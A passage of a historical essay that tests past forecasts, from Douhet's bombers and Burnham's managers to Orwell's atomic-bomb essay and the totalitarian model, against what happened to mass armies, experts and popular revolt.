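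The investigators found that morale did fall. People lost faith in their leaders and in victory, listened to forbidden radio stations and above all wanted the war to end. The investigators concluded that Germans would have voted themselves out of the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. But they lived in a police state, which in 1944 arrested one German in every thousand for a political offence. Absenteeism rose late in the war and productivity fell somewhat, but most people kept going to work.

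Douhet was right that bombing would make people desperate for peace, but he did not explain how they would get it from a dictator. Hitler still needed German workers, but they had no safe way to strike, and he could partly replace them. By August 1944 more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them there by force.

Production held up for more practical reasons. Many German factories had been running only one shift a day, and the country had drawn fewer women into industry than in the first war, so output could grow. Arms output roughly tripled after Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942. British raids burned out city centres, but most industrial plants stood on the outskirts, and output in the cities that the investigators studied largely recovered within weeks. The steel industry collapsed and electricity supplies failed badly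 only from the autumn of 1944, under much heavier bombing. By then so much else was going wrong that the investigators could not isolate the effect of the later city raids.

They nevertheless judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) repeats that judgment in its title. This does not vindicate Douhet's theory, because the Allies had planned from the start to win by invading, and about 159,000 British and American airmen died or were captured in the air war.

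Japan is a harder case because it surrendered in August 1945 before anyone had invaded its main islands. American bombers had burned most of its large cities and dropped two atomic bombs. Japan had also lost its navy and most of its merchant ships, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. The emperor and a divided government decided to surrender, and no popular uprising forced them to.

### Would a tank army have seized power?

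The French Republic fell in July 1940 through a vote of parliament, not through any action by de Gaulle's soldiers. The vote gave full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain, who had firmly defended the idea of the nation in arms.

Events in Spain gave the left some reason to worry. In July 1936 Spanish generals rose against an elected government, and their best troops were the professionals and Moroccan volunteers of the army in Africa. German and Italian aircraft helped carry these men to the mainland. But these troops could not take the whole country alone, and both sides eventually conscripted hundreds of thousands of men. The generals who rebelled in Algiers in 1961 also relied on professional paratroopers, and conscripts defied them.

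Professionals could also capture a government's buildings and still be unable to govern. In March 1920 a brigade of volunteer soldiers marched into Berlin to install a nationalist government under Wolfgang Kapp. Seeckt, then a senior officer, refused to send the army against them. The elected ministers fled, and the Social Democrats and trade unions called a general strike. Trains stopped, the electricity went off, and many officials refused Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days.

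Statistical evidence suggests that mechanization has made coups less likely since the late 1970s. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers with coup attempts worldwide from 1979 to 2019. Attempts occurred in 155 of the 6,153 country-years studied. An increase from zero to about three vehicles per 100 soldiers was associated with a fall in the yearly chance of an attempt from 3.5 to 1.8 per cent. The link remained after the study controlled for population, national income, type of government, military spending and armed conflict.

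Their explanation is that officers planning a coup must work in secret, so they have to guess how many units will join them. If they guess wrong, they may face a short gunfight in a lightly armed force, but a tank battle in the capital in a mechanized one. Armoured units are also usually based outside cities, so other troops and civilians can see them coming and block the roads, as happened to some of the tanks in the failed Turkish coup of 2016. These risks make officers less likely to attempt a coup.

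Choulis and colleagues also consider whether governments buy officers' loyalty with new equipment. They think this is not the main reason, because the link between mechanization and coups remains when they hold military spending constant. But they did not observe plotters weighing the risks, so their proposed mechanism is an inference. Adding mechanization to their model only very slightly improved its predictions of coups in data held back for testing.

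The finding does not settle the French argument either. It comes from comparing armies with more and fewer vehicles, whereas the French left worried about professionals replacing conscripts. The proposed mechanism also works best when several units have tanks and can fight each other. De Gaulle wanted to put France's most powerful armour into a single corps, whose commander would have had fewer rivals to fear.

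### How the forecasts fared

The writers' technical premise was right about tanks but wrong about bombers. Massed armour broke open a front in 1940, six years after de Gaulle's book and fifteen after Liddell Hart's. Bombers did not paralyse any major power within days in the thirty years after Douhet or Liddell Hart wrote.

Their prediction that governments would need fewer people was wrong. Fuller had predicted an army of 60,000 for 1946, but the British army had nearly three million soldiers when Germany surrendered in 1945. De Gaulle's error was smaller, because he never proposed to do without reserves, but conscripts proved able to fight in the armoured divisions that he thought required professionals. Spengler's prediction covered two generations, until about 1982, when the United States and the Soviet Union each still had more than two million people under arms. Many armies did shrink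 to hundreds of thousands after the Cold War, but that was too late to fulfil these predictions.

Only Spengler clearly forecast that ordinary people would lose power, and the dictators who soon appeared don't confirm his forecast. Mussolini and Hitler rose through mass parties, and Hitler then conscripted millions, so neither owed his power to a small army that had made the masses unnecessary. Spengler's forecast is therefore a miss, but his technical premise is unscored because he named no machine. Fuller, Liddell Hart and de Gaulle each get a partial hit for the tank. Seeckt gets a more doubtful partial hit, because the highly trained mobile troops who won in 1940 needed a mass army behind them. Douhet's forecast is a miss, and his political conclusion was the reverse of Spengler's, since he expected bombing to give civilians the power to end a war.

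## Rule by engineers and managers, 1871 to 1941

Fuller and de Gaulle wanted specialists to fight under someone else's orders, but other writers thought the specialists would end up giving the orders. These writers reasoned that modern weapons and industry stop working without people who understand them, so a ruler would need a few thousand experts and could ignore most other people. They expected the experts to realize this eventually and rule for themselves.

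### Renan's scholars and Wells's abyss

The French historian Ernest Renan left Paris at the end of April 1871, when the revolutionary Commune held the city, and spent May at Versailles writing three dialogues. He published them in 1876 in *Dialogues et fragments philosophiques*. One of his characters, Théophraste, fears that a greedy and envious democracy will ruin civilisation. He argues that armies can master an unarmed crowd but have an incurable weakness, because their soldiers come from the people. He would feel safer if a few sages controlled humanity by secret means that required too much science for the masses to copy.

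Another character, Théoctiste, develops this idea the next day. He argues that scientific weapons help governments against crowds, as horses and armour once helped nobles against peasants. In time, he predicts, the scholars who understood the most terrible machines would form "a league able to dispose of the very existence of the planet" (translated in Printculture's *Planetary Thinking of 1876*). They would rule by terror, and the idea of revolt would die out.

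His friend Eudoxe objects that such monsters would find nobody to carry out their orders. Théoctiste answers that they could keep a troop in some corner of Asia made up of Bashkirs or Kalmyks, whom he imagines as obedient machines without moral scruples. This weakens his case considerably, since the scholars would depend on that troop much as colonial governments depended on local soldiers. He also says that a thinker must find people willing to do his share of the labour without understanding his work. Renan's scholars would therefore no longer depend on citizen soldiers, but they would still need workers.

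Renan wrote in his preface that he did not share his characters' opinions, and Théoctiste calls his own ideas dreams. If they count as a forecast, the forecast was wrong, because no such weapon existed within thirty years. When the atomic bomb arrived in 1945, scholars did not control it. The American project to build it employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. That June, some of its scientists asked the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, but the government used it without a demonstration.

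In *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, H. G. Wells offered a "sincerely intended forecast" of the new century. He thought machines were making unskilled labourers useless while creating a need for engineers, mechanics and doctors. He called those made useless "the People of the Abyss". He expected popularly elected politicians to blunder into wars, which the countries best run by trained experts would win. The experts would therefore take charge of a state he called the New Republic. Wells expected the dominant nation before the year 2000 to be one that had ruthlessly educated, sterilised, deported or poisoned its People of the Abyss.

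H. G. Wells still distrusted voters in 1914, as Malik (2024) points out in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*. In his novel of that year, *The World Set Free*, an unelected world government takes over after an atomic war, and a king remarks that "the governed will show their consent by silence".

When war came in 1914, Britain needed the people Wells had written off. More than five million men served in the British army, and nearly a million women worked in munitions. In 1918 parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and most women over 30, partly because it could hardly refuse men who had fought. Wells was right that demand for technical training would grow, but by 2000 no great power had replaced its politicians with the New Republic he predicted.

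### Veblen's strike of the engineers

The American economist Thorstein Veblen described a way for experts to take power. In essays from 1919, which became *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he argued that industrial processes were so closely linked that a failure in one disturbed all the others. Coal, steel, transport and electricity depended on each other, and he believed only engineers understood how. He said owners held output down to keep prices up, and he reported estimates that engineers could raise output by 300 to 1,200 per cent if they were free to run industry as they saw fit.

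Veblen concluded that the owners ruled only as long as the engineers let them. He thought a general strike by technical specialists, "a minute fraction of one per cent" of the population, could disable the country's industry within a few weeks.

Veblen spent most of his last chapter explaining why no such revolution was near, though many readers thought he was predicting one. Engineers were employees whom businessmen could fire. They were scattered among many firms and fairly content, and the public thought of them as cranks who needed a sensible businessman to watch over them. A strike by engineers would only cause hardship unless the population tolerated it and workers in transport and heavy industry actively supported it. The engineers would then have to run everything better than the owners had, starting on the first day, because Veblen believed that an industrial population had too little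 in reserve to survive even a short failure. He thought Soviet Russia had got through its revolution because its villages could still feed and clothe themselves.

Some of Veblen's contemporaries expected business to collapse within two years. He disagreed, because industry was so productive that it could absorb enormous waste. He never claimed that engineers could do without the workers, and his argument leaves the final decision to ordinary people, so it does not make them dispensable.

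Two strikes by experts support his view. After the Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917, civil servants and bank employees in Petrograd refused to work for them, and the State Bank would not release money. The new government sent armed men to the bank, dismissed strikers and promoted junior staff, and the strike faded within a few months. In December 2002, managers and technicians at Venezuela's state oil company joined a strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Within weeks, oil output fell from about three million barrels a day to a small fraction of that, much as Veblen would have predicted. But Chávez had the support of the army and a large popular following. He dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half the workforce, and stayed in office. The country went through a deep recession, and the company never fully recovered the skills it had lost.

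### Technocracy, 1932 and 1933

Howard Scott, who had known Veblen in New York, turned the idea into a brief national craze. In 1932 Scott and Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia, were compiling charts of energy use, output and employment in American industry over the previous century. They called their programme Technocracy.

Scott argued that engines and electricity let each worker produce more every year, so industry needed fewer workers, and those who lost their jobs could not buy what the machines made. Businesses and consumers borrowed to make up for the lost spending. Since debt grew faster than production, he reasoned, the "price system" would break down within a few years, and only engineers would know how to keep the country running. The argument sounded plausible to many people that winter, when about a quarter of the American labour force was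 unemployed.

Scott wanted to replace money with energy accounting. As his followers later worked it out, engineers would measure all the energy that the continent's equipment used in a period ($E$), subtract the energy needed for upkeep and new plant ($E_u$) and for public services ($E_p$), and divide the rest equally among $N$ adults:

$$c = \frac{E - E_u - E_p}{N}$$

Each adult would receive certificates worth the same number of units of energy. A pair of shoes would cost the energy that went into making it. Nobody could lend, sell or inherit certificates, and they would expire at the end of each period, so nobody could grow rich from them. The weakness of this plan is that it sets prices by energy alone. A day of a surgeon's work uses little energy, but a country with few surgeons needs some way to decide who gets one.

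Newspapers covered Technocracy almost daily around the end of 1932. Then reporters found that Scott lacked the academic qualifications he claimed, and critics found exaggerations in his figures. The American Engineering Council, which spoke for the main engineering societies, condemned the movement. On 13 January 1933 Scott gave a rambling speech on national radio. Within two weeks Rautenstrauch had broken with him and Columbia had ended its connection with the project. Public attention moved to Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in March and began rescuing banks and funding relief.

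Scott founded Technocracy Inc. that year. Its members, who wore grey suits, avoided elections because they expected the public to turn to them after the collapse. The forecast was partly right, since output per worker kept rising, but the economy started to recover in 1933 and wartime production later ended mass unemployment. The fear that machines would leave most people without work returned in the 1950s with the computer.

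### Burnham's managers

James Burnham, a philosopher at New York University who had recently broken with Trotsky's movement, wrote *The Managerial Revolution* in 1940 and published it in 1941. He believed that capitalism was dying and that socialism would not replace it. He argued that power was passing to managers (executives, technicians, officials and soldiers) because they controlled production from day to day while the owners only collected the profits. He expected the managers to abolish private ownership, keep the privileges for themselves and rule over a mass of near-slaves. He thought the Soviet Union had gone furthest in this direction, with Nazi Germany close behind and Roosevelt's New Deal at an early stage.

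Burnham made unusually specific predictions. He expected the managerial revolution to be complete by the mid-1960s, about fifty years after the First World War began. George Orwell collected Burnham's wartime predictions in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946).

| Prediction | Written | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany wins the war | 1940 | Germany surrendered in May 1945 | Miss |
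| Even if Germany loses, nobody can break it up | 1940 | The Allies divided it in 1945, and it reunited only in 1990 | Miss |
| Germany, Japan and the United States become the cores of three superstates | 1940 | The United States and the Soviet Union became the superpowers | One right out of three |
| Germany attacks the Soviet Union only after defeating Britain | 1940, again in spring 1941 | Germany attacked in June 1941 with Britain undefeated | Miss |
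| The Soviet Union splits, its west joining Europe and its east joining Asia | 1940, again in 1941 | It survived the war and lasted until 1991 | Miss |
| The new managerial powers destroy the British Empire | 1940 to 1941 | Most of the empire was gone by the mid-1960s, but Britain had won the war | Right result, wrong cause |
| Managers replace owners as the ruling class everywhere | 1940 | Private owners survived in the West and Japan, and party leaders ruled the communist states | Miss |

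Orwell dated each of Burnham's statements and compared it with the war news. At the end of 1941, when German troops were outside Moscow, Burnham wrote as if the Soviet Union were already breaking up. Early in 1944, just after a new Soviet agreement with Japan, he expected the two countries to work together against the United States. The next winter, when the Red Army was advancing quickly, he thought it was on its way to conquering all of Eurasia. Orwell wrote that each time Burnham was "predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening".

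Orwell blamed this on a worship of power. That is a guess about Burnham's motives, but the pattern is clear from the dates, and others shared it. Renan imagined rule by scientific weapons months after Prussian artillery had helped defeat France. Scott announced the end of the price system near the bottom of the Depression. According to Stabile's *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy* (1987), Veblen looked first to workers and later to engineers to change society, each time in response to the group's own activism.

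Orwell did not think these errors disproved the theory, and he thought Burnham was more right than wrong about the recent past. He also considered it a minor mistake that Burnham had confused managers with party chiefs, since ordinary people would suffer under either. The mistake is minor if the question is whether ordinary people lose power, but it matters for Burnham's theory that power comes from knowing how to run things, because Stalin held power without running factories.

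Burnham's theory also gives ordinary people more importance than his description of them as near-slaves suggests. According to Orwell's summary of Burnham's next book, a new ruling class has to deceive the masses because it cannot win without their cooperation. That class therefore has a problem whenever people stop believing it.

### Why the experts stayed employees

Like medieval peasants, the experts were needed but did not act together. They had the schooling and the freedom to organise that peasants lacked, but they seldom wanted the same things. Engineers at railways competed with engineers at road builders, and many hoped to become managers or owners. Veblen himself complained that businesslike older men ran the engineering societies.

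An employer could also replace a disobedient expert with an ambitious one. The Soviet government did this with exceptional brutality. It tried 53 mining engineers and officials for sabotage in 1928, and in 1930 it accused a group of leading engineers of plotting to take over the state. The court sentenced the main defendant, the boiler expert Leonid Ramzin, to death, but the government spared him and put him back to work, and in 1943 he won a Stalin Prize for a boiler. Stalin needed Ramzin's knowledge but did not have to share power with him to get it.

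In democracies, experts lacked the votes to rule. Herbert Hoover, a successful mining engineer, was president of the United States when Technocracy became famous, and in November 1932 he lost 42 of the 48 states to Franklin Roosevelt, a lawyer. Roosevelt hired dozens of professors and dropped some of them when their advice became inconvenient.

### Influence without office

The best defence of Burnham and Veblen is that managers and engineers did gain influence, though slowly and without the seizure of power the two men looked for. Orwell accepted that the managerial class was growing and that individual shareholders mattered less. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means found that managers, not owners, controlled about 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. Civilian employment in the American federal government grew from about 600,000 in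 1930 to a million in 1940. By 2002 all nine members of the committee at the top of China's Communist Party had trained as engineers.

None of these figures shows that the experts could get their way against opposition. A minister with ten times the staff may just have ten times as many people obeying him. The Chinese engineers rose through the party, and ten years later the party chose leaders who mostly had other training. In Britain, elected politicians nationalized the coal mines in 1947 and put a board of managers in charge. This looked much like Burnham's revolution, but other elected politicians later sold the industry. American shareholders showed in the hostile takeovers of the 1980s that they could still remove managers.

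Better evidence would be a dispute in which experts prevailed over elected politicians or owners, who then needed them too much to dismiss them. Ordinary people would have lost power as well only if voters or strikers could not reverse the result. Central banks provide the closest example. In June 2015 the European Central Bank refused to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks, and the Greek government had to close them. A week later 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the creditors' rescue terms. Their government accepted similar terms within about a week, and neither it nor the voters could dismiss the central bankers. But the bankers had not beaten elected politicians on their own, because the finance ministers of the other euro countries had insisted on the terms, and most of those ministers answered to voters at home.

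## Orwell's forecast about the atomic bomb, 1945

On 19 October 1945, soon after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the left-wing weekly Tribune published George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*. Orwell based its forecast on Burnham's theory, seven months before he listed Burnham's failed predictions. He excused Burnham's mistake in expecting Germany to win the war and accepted his picture of a world split among three great empires. Orwell added that the empires' subjects might never be able to overthrow them, because the atomic bomb was too expensive for ordinary people to make.

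### The argument

Orwell complained that newspapers had printed diagrams of protons and neutrons but little about how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world into barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state. He gathered from President Truman's remarks that the real bomb was hugely expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to build it.

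The bomb's cost mattered to Orwell because he thought that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that when the weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Almost any country could make muskets, and he thought they had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex, but Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could get hold of them and fight for independence. In his view, every advance since then had favoured the state over the individual. By his count, five countries could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945.

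Orwell expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years. He thought the two or three super-states that owned it would probably agree tacitly never to use it on each other. They would use it, or threaten to, only against people who could not strike back. Since they could not conquer one another, they would go on ruling the world between them, each under a self-elected oligarchy. The bomb might end large wars while "robbing the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt", and the result could be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity.

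Orwell hedged most of these steps with "may" or "suppose". He also wrote that a new weapon or "method of fighting" might reverse the trend if it did not depend on huge concentrations of industrial plant.

### What happened to each claim

The thirty-year deadline falls in 1975, except for the claim about revolt, which has none because Orwell expected the condition to last indefinitely.

| Claim | By 1975 | By 2026 | Score |
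|---|---|---|---|
| Few countries can make the bomb | Six had tested one, and Israel probably had some | Nine have it | Right, though he guessed low |
| The great powers will not use it on each other | They had not | They still have not | Right so far |
| They will use it, or threaten to, against people who cannot retaliate | Threats, but no use | The same | Half right |
| Two or three super-states will divide the world | Two led rival blocs, but many countries joined neither | No such division | Partly right until 1991 |
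| A self-elected oligarchy will rule each of them | True of the Soviet Union and China, but not of the United States | Still true of China | Two out of three |
| Ordinary people will lose all power to revolt | Cubans and Algerians had revolted and won | The Soviet Union had fallen too | Wrong |

His best prediction was the long standoff. According to *George Orwell and the origin of the term 'cold war'* (Oxford University Press), he seems to have been the first to apply the phrase "cold war" to the post-war world, two years before the journalist Walter Lippmann popularized it. But large wars did not end. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, in a war that killed more than two million people.

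He was also right that the bomb would stay scarce. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States have about 83 per cent of the warheads available for use. North Korea, one of the world's poorer countries, has perhaps 60, so a determined government no longer needs a large industrial economy to build them.

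The number of independent countries has grown since 1945, although Orwell expected it to shrink. The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members today. These figures exaggerate the growth a little because the founders did not include Germany and Japan, though they did include India, which Britain still ruled. Most of the new members were former colonies.

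Newly independent countries often came under the rule of local autocrats. *Democracy's Third Wave* (Huntington, 1991) counts 12 democracies in 1942, 36 in 1962 and 30 in 1975, so Orwell's pessimism looked less mistaken at the deadline than it had in 1962. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses different criteria and counts 36 democracies in 1975, a peak of 95 in 2016, and 87 at the end of 2025, compared with 92 autocracies. Because some countries are hard to classify, the 2025 count of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

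The record looks worse when measured by population. Our World in Data, a statistics site, estimates that about 440 million people, a little under a fifth of humanity, lived in democracies in 1950. Nord and colleagues put the share at 50 per cent in 2005 and 26 per cent in 2025.

The recent decline in democracy does not support Orwell's forecast, because the bomb does not seem to have caused it. Nord and colleagues find that media censorship is the most common tactic among governments that are becoming more autocratic, with 32 of 44 using it. They classify five of the nine nuclear states as autocracies (Russia, China, North Korea, India and Pakistan) and four as democracies, which is close to the split among all countries. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but they do not suggest that owning the bomb makes a government despotic.

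### Why the bomb did not stop revolts

A government cannot police a city with an atomic bomb. To break a strike, it has to find and arrest the organisers while leaving everyone else able to work. An atomic bomb would kill the government's own officials, supporters and taxpayers along with the strikers. The strikers would know this, so the threat would not frighten them much. Using the bomb would also kill the people whom Orwell's oligarchs lived by exploiting.

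South Africa comes closest to testing whether the bomb could help a government control its own people. Its white minority government built six atomic bombs, mainly because it feared Soviet-backed forces in the region. It used police, soldiers and emergency laws against strikes and uprisings in the black townships. It dismantled the bombs a few years before the 1994 election ended white rule.

France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 but still had to leave Algeria two years later. During the generals' revolt of April 1961, French technicians set off another device there. Historians disagree about whether the French government hurried the test to keep the device out of the rebel generals' hands. If it did, having the bomb gave an unstable government another security problem.

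The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 warheads when it broke up in 1991. The men who tried to seize power in Moscow that August included the defence minister, who had one of the country's three nuclear briefcases, and they gave up after three days.

The bomb did help some rulers indirectly, by keeping foreign armies away. Orwell had seen this possibility when he wrote that nuclear powers would be unable to conquer one another. When Hungarians rose against Soviet control in 1956, fear of nuclear war was one reason no Western army came to help them. But rulers protected from invasion still needed soldiers willing to put down revolts, as the Soviet army did in Hungary with tanks.

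Orwell soon became more hopeful. In his 1946 essay on Burnham, he predicted that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, because slavery was no longer a stable basis for society. He did not explain how this fitted with his forecast about the bomb.

### The exception Orwell allowed for

Guerrilla war needed little industry, and by 1945 Mao Zedong's communists had been waging it in the Chinese countryside for years. They won power in 1949. The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov that year, and factories in many countries later made tens of millions of these cheap automatic rifles. In December 1956, Fidel Castro landed with about 80 men in Cuba, some 90 miles from Florida. Two years later he overthrew a dictator whom the United States had armed.

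In *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, the historian Carroll Quigley (1983) tried to explain why the most destructive weapons failed against such opponents. He argued that a war is won by breaking the enemy's organisation. Bombing can do this to an industrial society, with its crowded cities and complex division of labour, but in Vietnam, he thought, it pushed people into dispersed forms of organisation that bombs could hardly damage. The Americans counted the dead and believed they were winning, although by his account most of the dead had not belonged to the Viet Cong organisation.

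In 1961 Quigley still hoped for new weapons and tactics cheap enough to make weapons of mass destruction "futile" (reprinted by the Independent Institute, 1983). He seems to have underrated what guerrillas had already done with old weapons and tactics. Nuclear states still struggle against opponents without the bomb. Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World’s Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026) lists Russia's war with Ukraine and the American war with Iran among the current cases. Cheap drones have made such opponents harder to beat.

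The guerrillas usually depended on other countries' industry. The Vietnamese communists got rifles, artillery and eventually tanks from China and the Soviet Union, and they took Saigon in 1975 with a conventional army. Orwell had allowed for weapons from abroad when he wrote that even the poorest nations could get rifles from somewhere.

If we treat the exception as part of the forecast, Cuba and Algeria don't count against Orwell, but the Soviet Union and South Africa still do, because guerrillas did not defeat either government in the field. Orwell was right about the bomb's cost and the standoff between its owners, but wrong that they could stop worrying about revolt.

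### Does the cost of weapons decide who rules?

Orwell's rule about weapons could be sound even though he misapplied it to the bomb. Sachdeva's *Suffrage (voting right) and the widespread availability of cheap and easy-to-use firearms* quotes a passage in which Quigley takes a similar view. By 1840 an American could buy a Colt revolver for $27 and a musket for not much more, and both were about as good as any weapon available. Citizen armies replaced professional ones, and democracies began to replace authoritarian governments, though chiefly where people could afford the guns.

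Orwell called both longbows and muskets democratic, but a table from the foreword to Quigley's book, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, puts bowmen under feudal monarchy and mercenaries with muskets under dynastic monarchy.

*Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) provides the strongest modern evidence that weapons affect regimes. It traces the spread of 29 military technologies, from rifles to combat helicopters, through all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. An autocrat who fears a revolt may buy more weapons, which would confuse cause and effect. Hariri and Wingender therefore estimated each country's arms level from what other countries had adopted, giving nearer countries more weight.

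The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* reports that the yearly chance of a democratic transition is about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed. Among a hundred autocracies, that would mean ten to twelve fewer transitions in a decade. Uprisings contributed to about two-thirds of successful democratisations in the period studied, so a government's ability to put them down matters a good deal.

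Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis, giving old weapons less weight and leaving out one country, decade or region at a time. The main findings largely held. Sen and colleagues were less sure of the assumption that the arms levels estimated from other countries are unrelated to a country's income, trade and wars. If that assumption is false, part of the effect may come from something other than weapons.

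Even if the result is right, it only partly supports Orwell. He thought expensive weapons helped despots, whereas Wingender told Scientia, a science outlet, that "ever cheaper" arms help them, because despots then need less money and fewer loyal men. The breech-loading rifle, which Orwell admired, is one of the 29 repressive technologies. The atomic bomb is not on the list, which covers only weapons a government could use against its own population.

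Other cases fit the rule badly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Democratic Advantage* points out that Germany and Japan fought effectively with mass armies of riflemen in the decades before 1942 and were autocracies for most of that time. Privately owned guns do not seem to protect people much either. Von Knebel finds little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed citizenry. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but the rebels of 2011 still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of armed citizenship reply that guns need only make repression harder. Orwell could also have answered that rifles at home matter little in an age of tanks, but he gave no way to decide which weapon is dominant. After 1945 the rule predicts despotism if that weapon is the bomb and popular government if it is the Kalashnikov.

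Ancient Athens suggests that the number of people a weapon needs matters more than its price. In the discussion below *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 forum essay that links democracy to mass armies, one commenter credits Athenian democracy to the city's hoplites, heavy infantrymen who generally bought their own armour and so were not the poorest citizens. Another commenter points to the trireme, a warship. Triremes were expensive, so by Orwell's rule they should have favoured the few. But each one needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens, and Athens could not ignore them. However, Persian kings also had fleets of triremes and never gave their rowers a vote.

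## The claim that modern dictatorships could not be overthrown, 1951 to 1991

Orwell feared that one very expensive weapon would end revolt. In the 1950s several scholars in the United States argued that a dictator did not need the atomic bomb to prevent revolt, because a single party with tanks, radio stations and a secret police could already control a society completely. Their theory became known as the totalitarian model. It drew on Nazi Germany, which had fallen only to foreign armies, and on Stalin's Soviet Union, which still existed.

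### Three versions of the claim

Hannah Arendt, a German-born philosopher who had fled the Nazis, said little about machines in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). According to the economist Timur Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), she thought communism weakened the ties of family, community, religion and profession, which left people dependent on the goodwill of the state and unable to organise a revolt. She did not think such regimes would last for ever. In a passage quoted in The Hannah Arendt Papers' *The Role of Experience in Hannah Arendt's Political Thought*, she looks ahead to a time when totalitarianism "has become a thing of the past".

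Technology matters much more in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (Friedrich and Brzezinski 1965), first published in 1956. Friedrich and Brzezinski regarded totalitarian rule as autocracy adapted to industrial society and gave it six features. In the 1965 edition's list of these features, reproduced in *The Totalitarian Syndrome*, they called the control of communications "technologically conditioned" and described the control of weapons similarly.

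| Feature | Part played by technology |
|---|---|
| An official ideology covering all of life | None |
| A single mass party, usually led by one man | None |
| Terror by the party or secret police | Some, since the police could use wiretaps and modern psychology |
| Near-complete control of mass communication | Essential |
| Near-complete control of weapons | Essential |
| Central direction of the economy | Indirect, since planners needed fast reports from factories |

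Democratic governments also control the heavy weapons in their countries. Friedrich and Brzezinski thought that a government that combined this control with police terror and a monopoly on propaganda had almost nothing to fear from a revolution at home.

In *Dictatorships & Double Standards* (1979), the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that right-wing autocracies sometimes became democracies but that no communist state ever had. The essay led Ronald Reagan to make her ambassador to the United Nations. She argued mainly that communist states could not reform themselves, and said less about whether a crowd could bring one down.

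### Chorley and the loyalty of soldiers

In *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), the British writer Katharine Chorley had already studied how armies behaved in past revolutions. Her main thesis, according to a 1944 Spectator review titled *Armies and Revolutions*, was that the conduct of the armed forces generally decides whether a revolution succeeds. She thought rebels could not win permanently against a modern professional army using its full strength. Engels had said much the same about barricades.

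Chorley and the totalitarian theorists therefore agreed that a crowd loses to a loyal army, but Friedrich and Brzezinski wrote as if the dictator controlled the weapons. In Chorley's account, he controls them only while soldiers obey him, so better tanks do not help him if their crews refuse to fire.

Her rule can become circular if the only evidence of disloyalty is that the revolution won. Barany (2013), in *Armies and Revolutions*, argues that an analyst who knows enough about an army, its state and its society can make a good guess beforehand.

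### Hungary and Poland

On 23 October 1956 the Hungarian secret police fired on a crowd outside the radio building in Budapest. Hungarian soldiers sent to help the police handed out weapons or joined the crowd, and most of the army stayed passive. Colonel Pál Maléter took tanks to a barracks to fight the insurgents, then joined them. The conscripts came from the same families as the demonstrators, and few wanted to die for a government that depended on Moscow. Soviet troops, who had no such ties, crushed the revolution in November. About 2,500 Hungarians died, many of them killed by Soviet troops.

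In *Totalitarian Imperialism* (1958), Arendt admired the "twelve long days" of the Hungarian revolution. People who were supposed to be too isolated to act together had set up workers' councils all over the country within days, with no party to lead them. She added an epilogue on Hungary to the second edition of her book (Berkowitz 2021, *Hannah Arendt and CLR James*). In *On Violence* (1970), she wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and she thought only robot soldiers could change that.

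In December 1970, soldiers and police killed more than 40 workers in Poland's Baltic ports, and the outcry brought down the communist party leader. When strikes spread from the Gdańsk shipyard in August 1980, his successor, Edward Gierek, did not want another massacre, and the strikers made one harder to carry out by staying inside the yards. The security forces held back, and the government agreed to an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about ten million members.

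In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law, and the security forces obeyed him. That autumn the government had kept conscripts past their discharge date so that it would not have to rely on new recruits who had just spent a year around Solidarity. Soldiers manned roadblocks and tanks, while special riot police carried out most of the violence and shot dead nine miners at the Wujek colliery. Cutting off the telephones also helped the government. But Solidarity survived underground, led new strikes in 1988 and won the partly free election of June 1989.

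### Leipzig and Romania

By October 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it fairly clear that he would not send troops to save other communist governments. East Germany still had its own forces, including the Stasi, a secret police force with about 91,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting.

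The security forces let the march pass. The crowd was larger than the commanders had expected and stayed peaceful, some militiamen had not reported for duty, and the leadership in Berlin gave no clear order to attack. The local party chief telephoned Egon Krenz, the senior official responsible for security, who promised to call back but did so only after the crowd had gone by. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

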